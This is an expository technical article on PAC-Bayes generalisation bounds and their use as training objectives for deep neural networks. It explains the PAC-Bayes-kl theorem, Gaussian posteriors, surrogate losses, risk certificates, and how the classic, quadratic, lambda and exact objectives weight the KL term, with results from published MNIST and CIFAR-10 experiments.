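# PAC-Bayes bounds as training objectives for deep networks: why they are hard to use and what hyperparameter tuning does to them

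## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and why one would train on it

A PAC-Bayes bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory that uses quantities measured on a training set to put an upper limit on the error a model will make on new data. The limit can fail, but only with a small probability that the user picks in advance, hence "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions over models that the bound compares, a prior fixed before training and a posterior produced by training. David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s, and since 2017 much of the interest in them has come from deep learning.

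A PAC-Bayes bound changes with a network's weights, so an obvious idea is to train the network by minimizing the bound. Networks trained this way have usually been less accurate than the same networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that lower the training loss. They have also needed more settings to be tuned, even though the method's appeal was that theory would do the tuning. Tuning might invalidate the guarantee, defeat the purpose of the method, or hide any benefit of a tighter bound. People often treat these as one question, but they have different answers.

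### Risk, and what training does to it

Suppose $n$ labelled examples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and a network with weights $w$ predicts the labels. A loss between 0 and 1 scores each prediction; the simplest is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The *risk* $L(w)$ is the average loss on new examples from the same distribution, which cannot be computed because the distribution is unknown. The *empirical risk* $\hat L(w)$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples at hand.

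If someone fixed $w$ without looking at the data, the two are close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L(w) \le \hat L(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the *failure probability*, the chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the inequality is false. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term is 0.005. This is also why held-out test data work so well. The network's weights are chosen without using them, so the weights count as fixed when the error is measured on those data.

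On the training data the argument breaks down, because training picks the weights precisely for having low error on those examples. The classical repair is the union bound. If the final model is one of $M$ candidates, divide the failure probability among them, which replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ by $\log(M/\delta)$, and the inequality then covers all $M$ at once. For small $M$ this is cheap. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, takes 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best empirical risk of 0.26, and gets a limit of 0.322. For a network it is hopeless. Alquier's second case is a small binary classifier for 100-by-100-pixel images with 100 hidden units and every weight equal to +1 or −1. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks, and with 10,000 examples the formula limits the error rate to about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip; an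 error rate cannot exceed 1, so either figure is equally useless.)

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The union bound can divide the failure probability unevenly among candidates. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) starts from a version that gives each candidate $f$ a share $P(f)$ and replaces $\log M$ with $\log(1/P(f))$. Candidates that looked promising beforehand get a larger share and therefore a tighter bound. But network weights vary continuously, so any single weight vector has probability zero under a smooth $P$, and $\log(1/P(f))$ is infinite.

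PAC-Bayes theory avoids this problem by treating the output of training as a distribution $Q$ over weights, called the *posterior*. The predictor draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction, and its risk $L(Q)$ and empirical risk $\hat L(Q)$ are the averages of $L(w)$ and $\hat L(w)$ over those draws. The guarantee therefore applies to this *stochastic predictor* and does not directly cover the ordinary network that uses the mean of $Q$ as its weights.

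The *prior* $P$ is a distribution over the same weights, chosen without the data on which the bound will be computed. The price of moving from one to the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when $Q = P$ and otherwise positive. If there are only finitely many candidates and $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, it equals $\log(1/P(f))$, so the union bound is a special case.

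For the Gaussian distributions that nearly everyone uses, with independent noise on each weight, the KL divergence is a sum of one term per weight. Moving a weight's mean one prior standard deviation away from the prior mean adds half a nat. Shrinking the weight's standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds about 1.8 nats. These amounts are small, but the total can be large because a network has so many weights.

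The Bayesian terms "prior" and "posterior" are misleading in PAC-Bayes. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* that the prior is only a reference distribution, and that no likelihood or updating rule has to connect it to the posterior. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs, and the bound is still valid when the prior is poorly chosen, though it will be loose.

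### The theorem

The result behind most of the work on neural networks is the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. Langford and Seeger proved it in 2001, and in 2004 Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, halved its logarithmic dependence on the sample size. Fix a prior $P$, a loss between 0 and 1 and a failure probability $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ examples, simultaneously for every distribution $Q$,

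$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le K, \qquad K = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, use the letter $K$ for this complexity term. The small kl on the left is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability $\hat L(Q)$ and one with probability $L(Q)$:

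$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The upper bound on the risk, called the *risk certificate*, is the largest $b$ whose divergence from the measured $\hat L(Q)$ is at most $K$. No simple formula gives this $b$, but a computer can find it immediately.

A cruder version is easier to read. The coin divergence is never less than $2(a-b)^2$ (Pinsker's inequality), and putting this into the theorem gives the square-root form,

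$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}.$$

The first term measures fit. Inside $K$, the KL divergence penalizes moving away from the prior, and dividing by $n$ spreads this penalty over the examples. The logarithm accounts for the confidence level and is small. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$ it is 9.2 nats, and making $\delta$ ten times smaller adds 2.3 more. In a deep network the KL divergence runs to thousands of nats, so it makes up nearly all of the complexity term.

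The square-root form is much looser than the theorem itself when the training error is near zero, as it usually is for trained neural networks. With no training errors and $K = 0.02$, it bounds the risk by 0.10, while the theorem bounds it by 0.02. Other simplifications give bounds between these two.

### Why anyone may minimise it

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality in the theorem holds simultaneously for every posterior distribution $Q$. A user can therefore search among posteriors as long and as aggressively as they like, using the same data, and the guarantee still covers the one they choose. Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, covers only a single model chosen before seeing the data.

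The proof is short enough to show where this freedom comes from. Take a weight vector $w$ fixed in advance. Maurer showed that the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\|L(w))}$ over possible training samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. Now average over weight vectors drawn from the prior as well. Since the prior does not depend on the sample, the order of the two averages makes no difference. A non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

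$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\|L(w))}\right] \le \frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

That is the only place where chance comes in, and $Q$ has not yet appeared. The rest is a deterministic fact, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which Alquier uses in the same way for a related bound: for any function $h$ of the weights and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[h(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{h(w)}\right].$$

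We substitute $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\|L(w))$ for $h(w)$ and divide by $n$. The coin divergence is convex, so the divergence between the averages $\hat L(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ is at most the average divergence, and the theorem follows.

The same proof requires a prior that does not depend on the training sample, because otherwise we could not swap the order of the averages over the prior and the sample. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) likewise states that the prior must be selected before the training sample is drawn and that the bound holds uniformly over all posteriors.

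The guarantee also doesn't require finding the best posterior. McAllester showed that for a finite set of models, the minimiser of a square-root bound is a Gibbs distribution, the prior reweighted by $e^{-\beta \hat L(w)}$ for some $\beta \ge 0$. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a deep network, so practitioners settle for whatever Gaussian gradient descent finds. This makes the bound looser, but it remains valid.

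### Vacuous bounds

A bound that only limits the error rate to some value above 100% is true but useless, and is called *vacuous*. The square-root form is vacuous when the KL divergence reaches $2n$ nats, however well the network fits, because $K$ is then slightly above 2 and $\sqrt{K/2}$ is slightly above 1. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training images, $2n$ is 120,000 nats. That is not a lot for a network. Spread over half a million weights, it is about a quarter of a nat each, the divergence that results from moving every weight by 0.7 of a prior standard deviation.

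For 60,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and a posterior that makes no training errors at all, the limits on the error rate are:

| KL divergence (nats) | $K$ | Square-root form | PAC-Bayes-kl theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.167 | 0.289 | 0.154 |
| 60,000 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.632 |
| 120,000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The theorem never gives a bound above 1, but a bound below 1 can still be nearly useless. Guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so an error bound of 0.865 guarantees performance barely better than guessing. With two balanced classes, any bound above 0.5 is vacuous because guessing is wrong only half the time.

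### What bound-based training was supposed to offer

Ordinary training minimises the training loss and uses other methods to prevent overfitting: a penalty on large weights, early stopping, or noise injected during training. Practitioners cannot choose the strength of these methods by minimising the training loss. For example, if a coefficient $c$ multiplies a penalty on the size of the weights, the loss plus the penalty is always smallest at $c = 0$. So practitioners hold back a validation set, train many times with different settings, and keep the setting that does best on it. They also hold back a test set to measure how well the selected model performs. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test share at 10 to 35 percent of the data.

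A bound would remove the need for all of this. The KL divergence between Gaussians contains the squared distance of the mean weights from the prior's centre, so it is a familiar kind of weight penalty, but its strength now follows from the theorem rather than from tuning. In the square-root form, at 10,000 nats and 60,000 examples, one more nat raises the bound by about as much as 0.87 of a misclassified training image. A change to the posterior that adds a nat therefore lowers the bound if it corrects one more image. At 1,000 nats, it would have to correct about 2.7 images. The user trains once, on all the data, and the final value of the bound is the certificate, recomputed for the error rate because training needs a smoother loss. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this *self-certified learning*, and they reserve the term for cases where the certificate is reasonably tight.

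Training on the bound is attractive, but it has two possible weaknesses. First, the trade-off it sets between training error and the penalty is right for the bound. If the bound lies far above the true risk, the posterior that minimises the bound may be a poor choice for reducing the true risk. Alquier makes a similar point about a parameter in a related bound, that when the bound is loose, the value that minimises it will probably not perform well. Second, the penalty depends on the width of the prior, which divides the squared distance. The theorem holds for any width fixed in advance but doesn't specify which one to use.

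### From McAllester to the first deep networks

McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, wanted to combine the informative priors of Bayesian methods with guarantees that hold whether or not the prior is right. Two years later, Langford and Caruana extended this work to very small neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 synthetic examples and on 200 examples from the ADULT data set. After training, they found how much noise on each weight alone raised the training error by a set amount (5% in the synthetic problem, 1% on ADULT), then rescaled all the noise together so that the total increase matched that amount. The resulting bounds were not vacuous and were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bounds for ordinary networks.

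Langford and Caruana also tested whether the bound's minimum could replace validation data in deciding when to stop training. On both problems the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples, but the true error was lowest at about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on ADULT. They called this weak prediction, which seems fair.

Testing weights one at a time fails in a large network, where most weights hardly affect the training error on their own. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, replaced the test with gradient descent on the bound itself. They wanted to explain why SGD generalises rather than improve on it. Other researchers had just shown that SGD can fit random labels, so the network's size could not be what prevented overfitting. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that good SGD solutions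 lie inside large regions of nearly equally good weights, and a low PAC-Bayes bound would be evidence of such a region.

They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, running SGD for 20 epochs and reaching near-perfect training accuracy. They then centred a Gaussian posterior on the SGD solution and the prior on SGD's random initial weights. For 200,000 further steps, they minimised a loss built from the square-root form, adjusting the mean and noise of every weight (and the prior's scale, which the certificate accounts for). They went back to the kl form to compute the final certificates. The smallest was 0.161, where the square-root form would have given about 0.24.

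| Network | Weights | SGD test error | Stochastic test error | KL (nats) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 3 hidden layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 2 hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 1 hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 (vacuous) |

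Across the six networks trained on true labels, the certificates ranged from 0.161 to 0.223, each valid with probability 0.965. The control run used random labels and the same architecture as the first row, so the best known upper bound on its VC dimension (a classical measure of what a class of models can fit) was also the same, at 26 million. SGD drove the training error on random labels below 1%, but the posterior had to move roughly forty times as far from the prior, measured by KL divergence, and the bound became vacuous. Unlike a parameter count, the certificate therefore depends on what the network learnt.

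This result deserves its reputation as a milestone because it was the first published non-vacuous bound for a trained network with more weights than examples, but it is a much weaker argument for training on bounds. The bounds were about five to six times the error of the same stochastic networks on held-out images. By comparison, ordinary evaluation on the 10,000 test images bounded the error of the SGD networks to within 0.005 of the measured value. Minimising the PAC-Bayes bound also roughly doubled the test error, from 0.013–0.018 for the SGD networks to 0.032–0.035 for the stochastic ones, even though the optimisation started from the SGD solution.

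Much tighter certificates followed, though Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the tightest all relied on priors trained on part of the data. Progress with data-free priors has been slow. García-Pérez and colleagues reached certificates of about 0.32 in 2025 on MNIST with all ten digits. They also reached 0.74 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a four-layer network with fewer than 10,000 weights. They believe this is the first non-vacuous result of its kind on CIFAR-10.

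## Writing the bound as a loss that gradient descent can minimise

The theorem holds for every posterior, but gradient descent cannot search through every distribution on half a million weights. It needs a finite set of parameters to adjust and an objective whose gradient it can estimate from a batch of examples. Dziugaite and Roy therefore replaced the general posterior with a Gaussian, the error rate with a smooth loss, and the numerical inversion with a simple formula. Most later work changes only one or two of these choices. The substitutions don't invalidate the final certificate, but they add computing time and make the loss that training minimises differ from the bound the user wants to be low.

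### A posterior that gradient descent can adjust

Let the posterior's independent Gaussians have means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, and let the prior's have means $\mu_{0,i}$ and, as is typical, a single standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The KL divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_i \left[\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_{0,i})^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12 + \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_i}\right],$$

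which takes one pass over the weights to compute. The first term penalises moving the mean, and the other three together penalise any change in the noise. (Laplace distributions have a similar formula. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried them on MNIST and saw no consistent difference.)

Training now adjusts two numbers per weight instead of one. A less obvious drawback is that assuming independence can increase the KL divergence. Two weights may be able to vary widely without making the network's predictions worse, as long as they vary together. An independent Gaussian cannot represent this, so both variances have to be small.

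Gradient descent also needs to know how the average loss over $Q$ responds to a change in $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$, and for a deep network no formula gives that average. The standard trick is to draw the randomness first. Take a standard normal number $v_i$ for each weight and set

$$w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i v_i.$$

With the $v_i$ held fixed, the loss is an ordinary function of the means and standard deviations. Backpropagation gives the slope $g_i$ of the loss in $w_i$, and from this the slope is $g_i$ in $\mu_i$ and $g_i v_i$ in $\sigma_i$. Over many draws these average to the slopes of the average loss, so one draw per step is enough, though it makes the steps noisier. To keep $\sigma_i$ positive, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train a number $\rho_i$ and set $\sigma_i = \log(1+e^{\rho_i})$. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, used $|\rho_i|^{3/2}$ instead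 and found that training was much faster.

A step of this kind takes at most about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary backpropagation. The number of steps can matter far more. Dziugaite and Roy used the whole training set for each step when they minimised the bound, and this stage took 10,000 times as many image presentations as the SGD run before it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used batches of 250 images and 100 epochs, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

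### A loss between 0 and 1

For a fixed draw of the weights, a tiny change in them almost never changes which images the network gets wrong. The error rate is therefore flat nearly everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The usual replacement is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy is smooth, but it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero, and the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1.

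Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues deal with this in two moves. They raise any probability below a floor $p_{\min}$ to that floor, and they divide the result by its largest possible value:

$$\ell = \frac{-\log \max(p_y,\, p_{\min})}{\log(1/p_{\min})}.$$

A floor of $10^{-5}$ worked well for them. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, 2019), an earlier version of the same project, tried floors from $10^{-2}$ down to $10^{-16}$. Values above $10^{-2}$ distorted the loss and led to a higher training loss, while lower ones made no visible difference. The distortion occurs because the loss is constant below the floor, so an image whose correct class has a probability under $p_{\min}$ has no influence on the gradient. A high floor therefore prevents the network from learning from its worst mistakes.

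At $p_{\min} = 10^{-5}$, the division shrinks the cross-entropy by a factor of 11.5 but leaves the KL term unchanged. In the square-root objective, this has the same effect on the direction of training as multiplying the whole square-root term by 11.5. The factor would be 4.6 for a floor of $10^{-2}$ and 36.8 for a floor of $10^{-16}$, so the floor acts partly as a KL coefficient. Rivasplata and colleagues describe the clipping but no division, so their finding that very low floors are harmless may not carry over to the rescaled loss.

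The rescaled loss also has an unfamiliar scale. A network that assigns probability 0.1 to each of ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, but its rescaled loss is only 0.2. A wrong prediction can have a loss as low as 0.06, because the correct class may have nearly half the probability. So we can infer little about the error rate from a bound of 0.1 on this loss alone.

Dziugaite and Roy made the opposite compromise. They used the logistic loss divided by $\log 2$, which is at least 1 on every mistake and therefore never falls below the error rate. But it has no upper limit, so the theorem does not apply to it. No useful smooth loss has both properties, because a loss that stays between 0 and 1 and is at least 1 on every mistake must equal 1 on all of them. Its gradient is then zero on the examples the network misclassifies.

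### The certificate at the end

After training, the user computes the certificate from the error rate and the original theorem. The certificate, written $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(\hat L(Q), K)$, is the largest risk that the theorem allows. Newton's method finds it in a few iterations, which take no noticeable time.

The expensive part is $\hat L(Q)$, the average training error over all networks in the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the user draws $N$ networks from $Q$, measures the training error of each, and takes the average $\hat L_N$. The average could be too low by chance. A second inversion covers that risk, with its own failure probability $\delta'$:

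$$L(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat L_N,\ \frac{\log(2/\delta')}{N}\right),\ K\right).$$

The statement holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$. The common choice, from Dziugaite and Roy, is $\delta = 0.025$, $\delta' = 0.01$ and $N = 150{,}000$, which gives a total confidence of 0.965. When the training error is 5%, the inner inversion adds about 0.002 to it.

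Running 150,000 networks on 60,000 images takes nine billion predictions, while the 100 epochs of training take six million, each followed by a backward pass. García-Pérez and colleagues report a few minutes per run with small networks and a modern graphics card. Clerico and colleagues call the full evaluation "extremely time-consuming". They drew only 10,000 networks when comparing settings, which raises the allowance at 5% error to about 0.007, but used 150,000 for their final figures.

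*A Note on the Efficient Evaluation of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Biggs, 2022) offers a general alternative that cuts this computation by a factor on the order of the dataset's size. Such a saving could come from testing each sampled network on a single training image picked at random. The outcomes are independent and each is a mistake with probability $\hat L(Q)$, so the inner inversion applies with the same $N$ but needs 150,000 predictions instead of nine billion.

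### Three objectives in closed form

Training requires the bound's gradient as well as the value needed for the certificate. Because $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$ has no simple formula, most researchers have trained on a looser bound that has one. Below, $\hat L$ is the empirical risk of $Q$ under whichever loss is in use, which in training is nearly always the clipped cross-entropy.

The *classic* objective is the square-root form, $\hat L + \sqrt{K/2}$. Dziugaite and Roy trained on a version of it with slightly larger constants, partly for convenience and partly because, they argued, the exact bound has zero slope where the square-root form exceeds 1, so training could not start from a vacuous bound. That overstates the problem. With no training errors and $K = 2$, the exact bound rises with $K$ at a rate of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the square-root form, so gradient descent could still follow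 it.

Rivasplata and colleagues introduced the *quadratic* objective. It starts from a sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) \ge (b-a)^2/(2b)$ for $a<b$. Put into the theorem, this gives

$$L(Q) \le \hat L + \sqrt{2\,L(Q)\,K}.$$

The unknown risk is now on both sides, but the inequality is quadratic in $\sqrt{L(Q)}$, and solving it yields

$$f_{\text{quad}} = \left(\sqrt{\hat L + K/2} + \sqrt{K/2}\right)^2.$$

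This formula is tighter than the classic one when the bound is below 1/4 and looser when it is above. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and later García-Pérez and colleagues, state this condition in terms of the true risk, but it depends on the value of the bound. For a network with a true error of 5% and a bound of 30%, the classic formula is tighter.

The *lambda* objective comes from a bound that Thiemann and colleagues proved in 2017. It removes the unknown risk from under the square root in another way. For any $\lambda > 0$, the term $\sqrt{2L(Q)K}$ is at most $\lambda L(Q)/2 + K/\lambda$. Collecting the risk on the left gives, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 2,

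$$f_{\lambda} = \frac{\hat L}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{K}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}.$$

The bound holds for all such $\lambda$ at once, so the user may tune $\lambda$ on the training data without adding a correction term to the bound. In practice, training alternates between adjusting $Q$ and adjusting $\lambda$.

The quadratic and lambda objectives look like competitors, and the experimental papers list them as separate methods. They are the same bound. Let $s = \sqrt{1 + 2\hat L/K}$. The best $\lambda$ is

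$$\lambda^* = \frac{2}{1+s},$$

and substituting it, with $\hat L = K(s^2-1)/2$, gives

$$f_{\lambda^*} = \frac{K(1+s)^2}{2} = \left(\sqrt{\hat L + K/2} + \sqrt{K/2}\right)^2 = f_{\text{quad}}.$$

The gradients with respect to the posterior also agree, because a small change in $\lambda$ around its best value has no first-order effect. Resetting $\lambda$ to $\lambda^*$ at every step is therefore the same as training on the quadratic objective.

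Any difference between the two objectives in experiments therefore comes from the optimisation, and mostly, it seems, from $\lambda$ lagging behind its best value, $\lambda^*$. For fixed $\lambda$, the lambda objective weights $K$ by $1/\lambda$ relative to the loss. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 1, which gives an initial weight of 1. For an untrained digit classifier with a rescaled loss of 0.2 and 60,000 examples, the KL divergence is zero, $K$ is about 0.00016, and $\lambda^*$ is about 0.04, so the quadratic objective begins with a weight near 25. In the run that Rivasplata and colleagues describe, $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and later rose to 0.75, so the weight on $K$ never went above about 2. A lighter penalty early in training should let the posterior move farther from the prior. In all four of the MNIST settings where Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the objectives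 with Gaussian weights, the lambda run ended with the larger KL divergence. For the fully connected network with a data-free prior, it was 0.186 nats per example, compared with 0.138 for the quadratic objective.

### A tighter formula, and no formula at all

García-Pérez and colleagues improved on an older bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin, $\hat L + 2K + \sqrt{2\hat L K}$, by showing that one of the two $K$s is unnecessary. Their *refined Tolstikhin–Seldin* objective is

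$$f_{\text{RTS}} = \hat L + K + \sqrt{2\hat L K}.$$

The refined bound is always at least as tight as the quadratic bound, and it improves on it most when training error is low. When $\hat L = 0$, the quadratic bound is $2K$ and the refined bound is $K$, which for small $K$ is almost exactly the value the theorem itself gives.

Training doesn't actually need a formula for the bound, though. It needs the slope, and implicit differentiation provides that. Let $b$ be the exact bound, defined by $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L\|b) = K$. Changing the posterior slightly changes $\hat L$, $K$ and $b$ together, and the equation has to remain true. Differentiating both sides and solving for the change in $b$ gives

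$$\nabla b = \frac{1}{\frac{1-\hat L}{1-b} - \frac{\hat L}{b}}\left[\log\frac{b\,(1-\hat L)}{\hat L\,(1-b)}\;\nabla\hat L + \nabla K\right].$$

At each step the program finds $b$ by Newton's method, computes the two coefficients, and treats them as constants while backpropagation computes $\nabla\hat L$ and $\nabla K$. Because $b is a single number, this adds almost no computation. The denominator cannot be zero because the logarithm in $K$ keeps $b$ strictly above $\hat L$.

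García-Pérez and colleagues present this as a generalisation of Germain and colleagues' 2009 method for linear classifiers, which recent work had overlooked. But Clerico and colleagues had already worked out the same two derivatives in 2021 and trained deep networks with them, so researchers could have dropped the closed-form objectives several years before most did.

Unlike the classic objective, the exact and quadratic objectives give slightly biased gradient estimates. Training estimates $\hat L$ from one batch and one draw of the weights. If the objective is linear in $\hat L$, as the classic and (for fixed $\lambda$) lambda objectives are, the errors in this estimate average out and the gradient is correct on average. If the objective is curved, the errors don't fully average out. Clerico and colleagues found that the slope of the exact bound varied by only 0.8% either way for one network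 and 2% for another over the range of their training error estimates. Estimates from small batches scatter more widely, however. With a true training error of 0.05, the error rate on a random batch of 250 images has a standard deviation of about 0.014. At $K = 0.1$, a deviation of that size changes the slope of the exact bound by 6 to 9%, which is probably tolerable given the other noise in training.

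### How heavily each objective weights the KL term

Where training goes depends mainly on the gradient's direction, since the learning rate can compensate for its overall size. That direction depends on the weight the objective gives $K$ relative to $\hat L$. When the loss is the error rate, this weight determines how many more training images the network must classify correctly to offset a one-nat increase in $K$.

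Take an empirical risk of 0.05 and $K = 0.1$, which with 60,000 examples means a KL divergence of about 6,000 nats.

| Objective | Bound | Slope in $\hat L$ | Slope in $K$ | Weight on $K$ relative to $\hat L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.274 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Quadratic, or lambda at its best $\lambda$ (0.83) | 0.291 | 1.71 | 2.06 | 1.21 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.250 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
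| Exact | 0.206 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0.63 |

The classic and quadratic objectives penalise each nat of KL divergence nearly twice as much as the exact bound does, so a posterior trained on either will stay closer to the prior than it should, even if the only aim is a low certificate. This follows from the form of the quadratic objective, whose weight of $(1+s)/2$ is never below 1, while the exact bound's weight falls towards zero as the training error does.

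The refined objective comes closer, but it also weights the KL term too heavily here. García-Pérez and colleagues say the reverse, that it underestimates the weight and so relaxes the KL penalty automatically. The calculation supports them only when $\hat L$ is below roughly a tenth of $K$. Their own refined run on MNIST finished far outside that range, with a surrogate loss of 0.050 and a $K$ of about 0.065, where the refined weight is about 0.90 and the exact weight about 0.74. The posterior in that run still ended up farther from its prior than in the run with the exact gradient (0.065 nats per example against 0.052). A heavier penalty should have kept it closer, so something else must account for the difference. The two runs may have had different priors, since the experiments covered a range of prior scales.

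A multiplier $\eta$ on the KL term can correct these weights. In the example, $\eta = 0.56$ gives the classic gradient the same direction as the exact one, and $\eta = 0.52$ does the same for the quadratic. Earlier work had justified KL coefficients below 1 only by trial and error, and García-Pérez and colleagues use this correction to explain why they so often improve certificates. The right multiplier changes with $\hat L$ and $K$, so a constant can match the direction of the exact gradient at the end of training but not throughout.

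### Training on one loss and certifying another

In nearly all the experiments, training lowers a bound on clipped cross-entropy, but the certificate is for the error rate. This breaks the assumption, made throughout the table, that $\hat L$ is the quantity the user wants to bound. The certificate is still valid, but the posterior that minimises the cross-entropy bound may not give a good bound on the error rate.

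Two published runs show how far apart they can be. Pérez-Ortiz et al. and García-Pérez et al. each trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, using the quadratic objective and a data-free prior.

| | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | García-Pérez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss on training data | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| KL divergence per example | 0.138 | 0.033 |
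| Quadratic objective, computed from the rows above | 0.330 | 0.196 |
| Certificate for the surrogate loss | 0.203 | 0.171 |
| Certificate for the error rate | 0.316 | 0.425 |

The later run minimised the quadratic objective much better than the earlier one, but its error certificate is eleven points worse. Stopping far from the minimum helped the earlier run, though the published figures are not enough to determine why it stopped there. Differences in prior scale or in the handling of the clipped loss could each be responsible.

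The weights on the KL term explain most of this. García-Pérez and colleagues' run with the exact gradient ended with a surrogate loss of 0.058, a training error of 0.207 and a $K$ of about 0.052. At that point, the right weight on $K$ is 0.86 for a bound on the surrogate loss. For a bound on the error rate, it is 1.34 per unit of error. One unit of surrogate loss corresponded to about 3.57 units of error in that run, so the second weight is 1.34/3.57, or 0.38, per unit of surrogate loss. Training with the exact gradient of the surrogate bound therefore penalised the KL divergence 2.3 times too heavily for minimising the bound on the error rate.

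Clerico and colleagues respond by dispensing with the surrogate. They point out that the average error rate over the whole posterior does change smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$. It is only the estimate from a finite number of sampled networks that is flat. So they sample the weights of the hidden layers and treat the last layer analytically. Once the hidden activations for an image are fixed, each output of the network is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian weights, and is therefore Gaussian itself, with a mean and variance that are easy to compute. With two classes, the probability of a mistake is

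$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{M_{\text{wrong}} - M_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{V_{\text{wrong}} + V_{\text{right}}}}\right),$$

where $M$ and $V$ are the means and variances of the two outputs and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This is smooth in all the trained parameters of the last layer, and through the activations in those of the hidden layers. With more classes there is no such formula, but sampling the outputs of the wrong classes and computing the chance that the right one falls below their maximum gives an unbiased estimate of both the error and its slope. Clerico and colleagues averaged 100 such samples. The method requires a last layer with independent Gaussian weights, which the standard posterior has anyway.

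Clerico and colleagues compared their method with the surrogate on a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST with a data-free prior, taking the best of 27 settings for each method. Their method lowered the error certificate from 0.192 to 0.145 with the classic objective and from 0.150 to 0.136 with the exact objective, with improvements in between for the quadratic and lambda objectives. The 27 settings included KL coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the surrogate runs had some opportunity to correct their weights, but their certificates were still worse. Deeper networks are harder to train this way from a random start. With 15 layers on CIFAR-10, the method could not lower the objective appreciably, so Clerico and colleagues first trained the means with ordinary cross-entropy. One likely reason is that $\Phi$ is almost flat far from zero, so the gradient is small when the network is confidently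 wrong.

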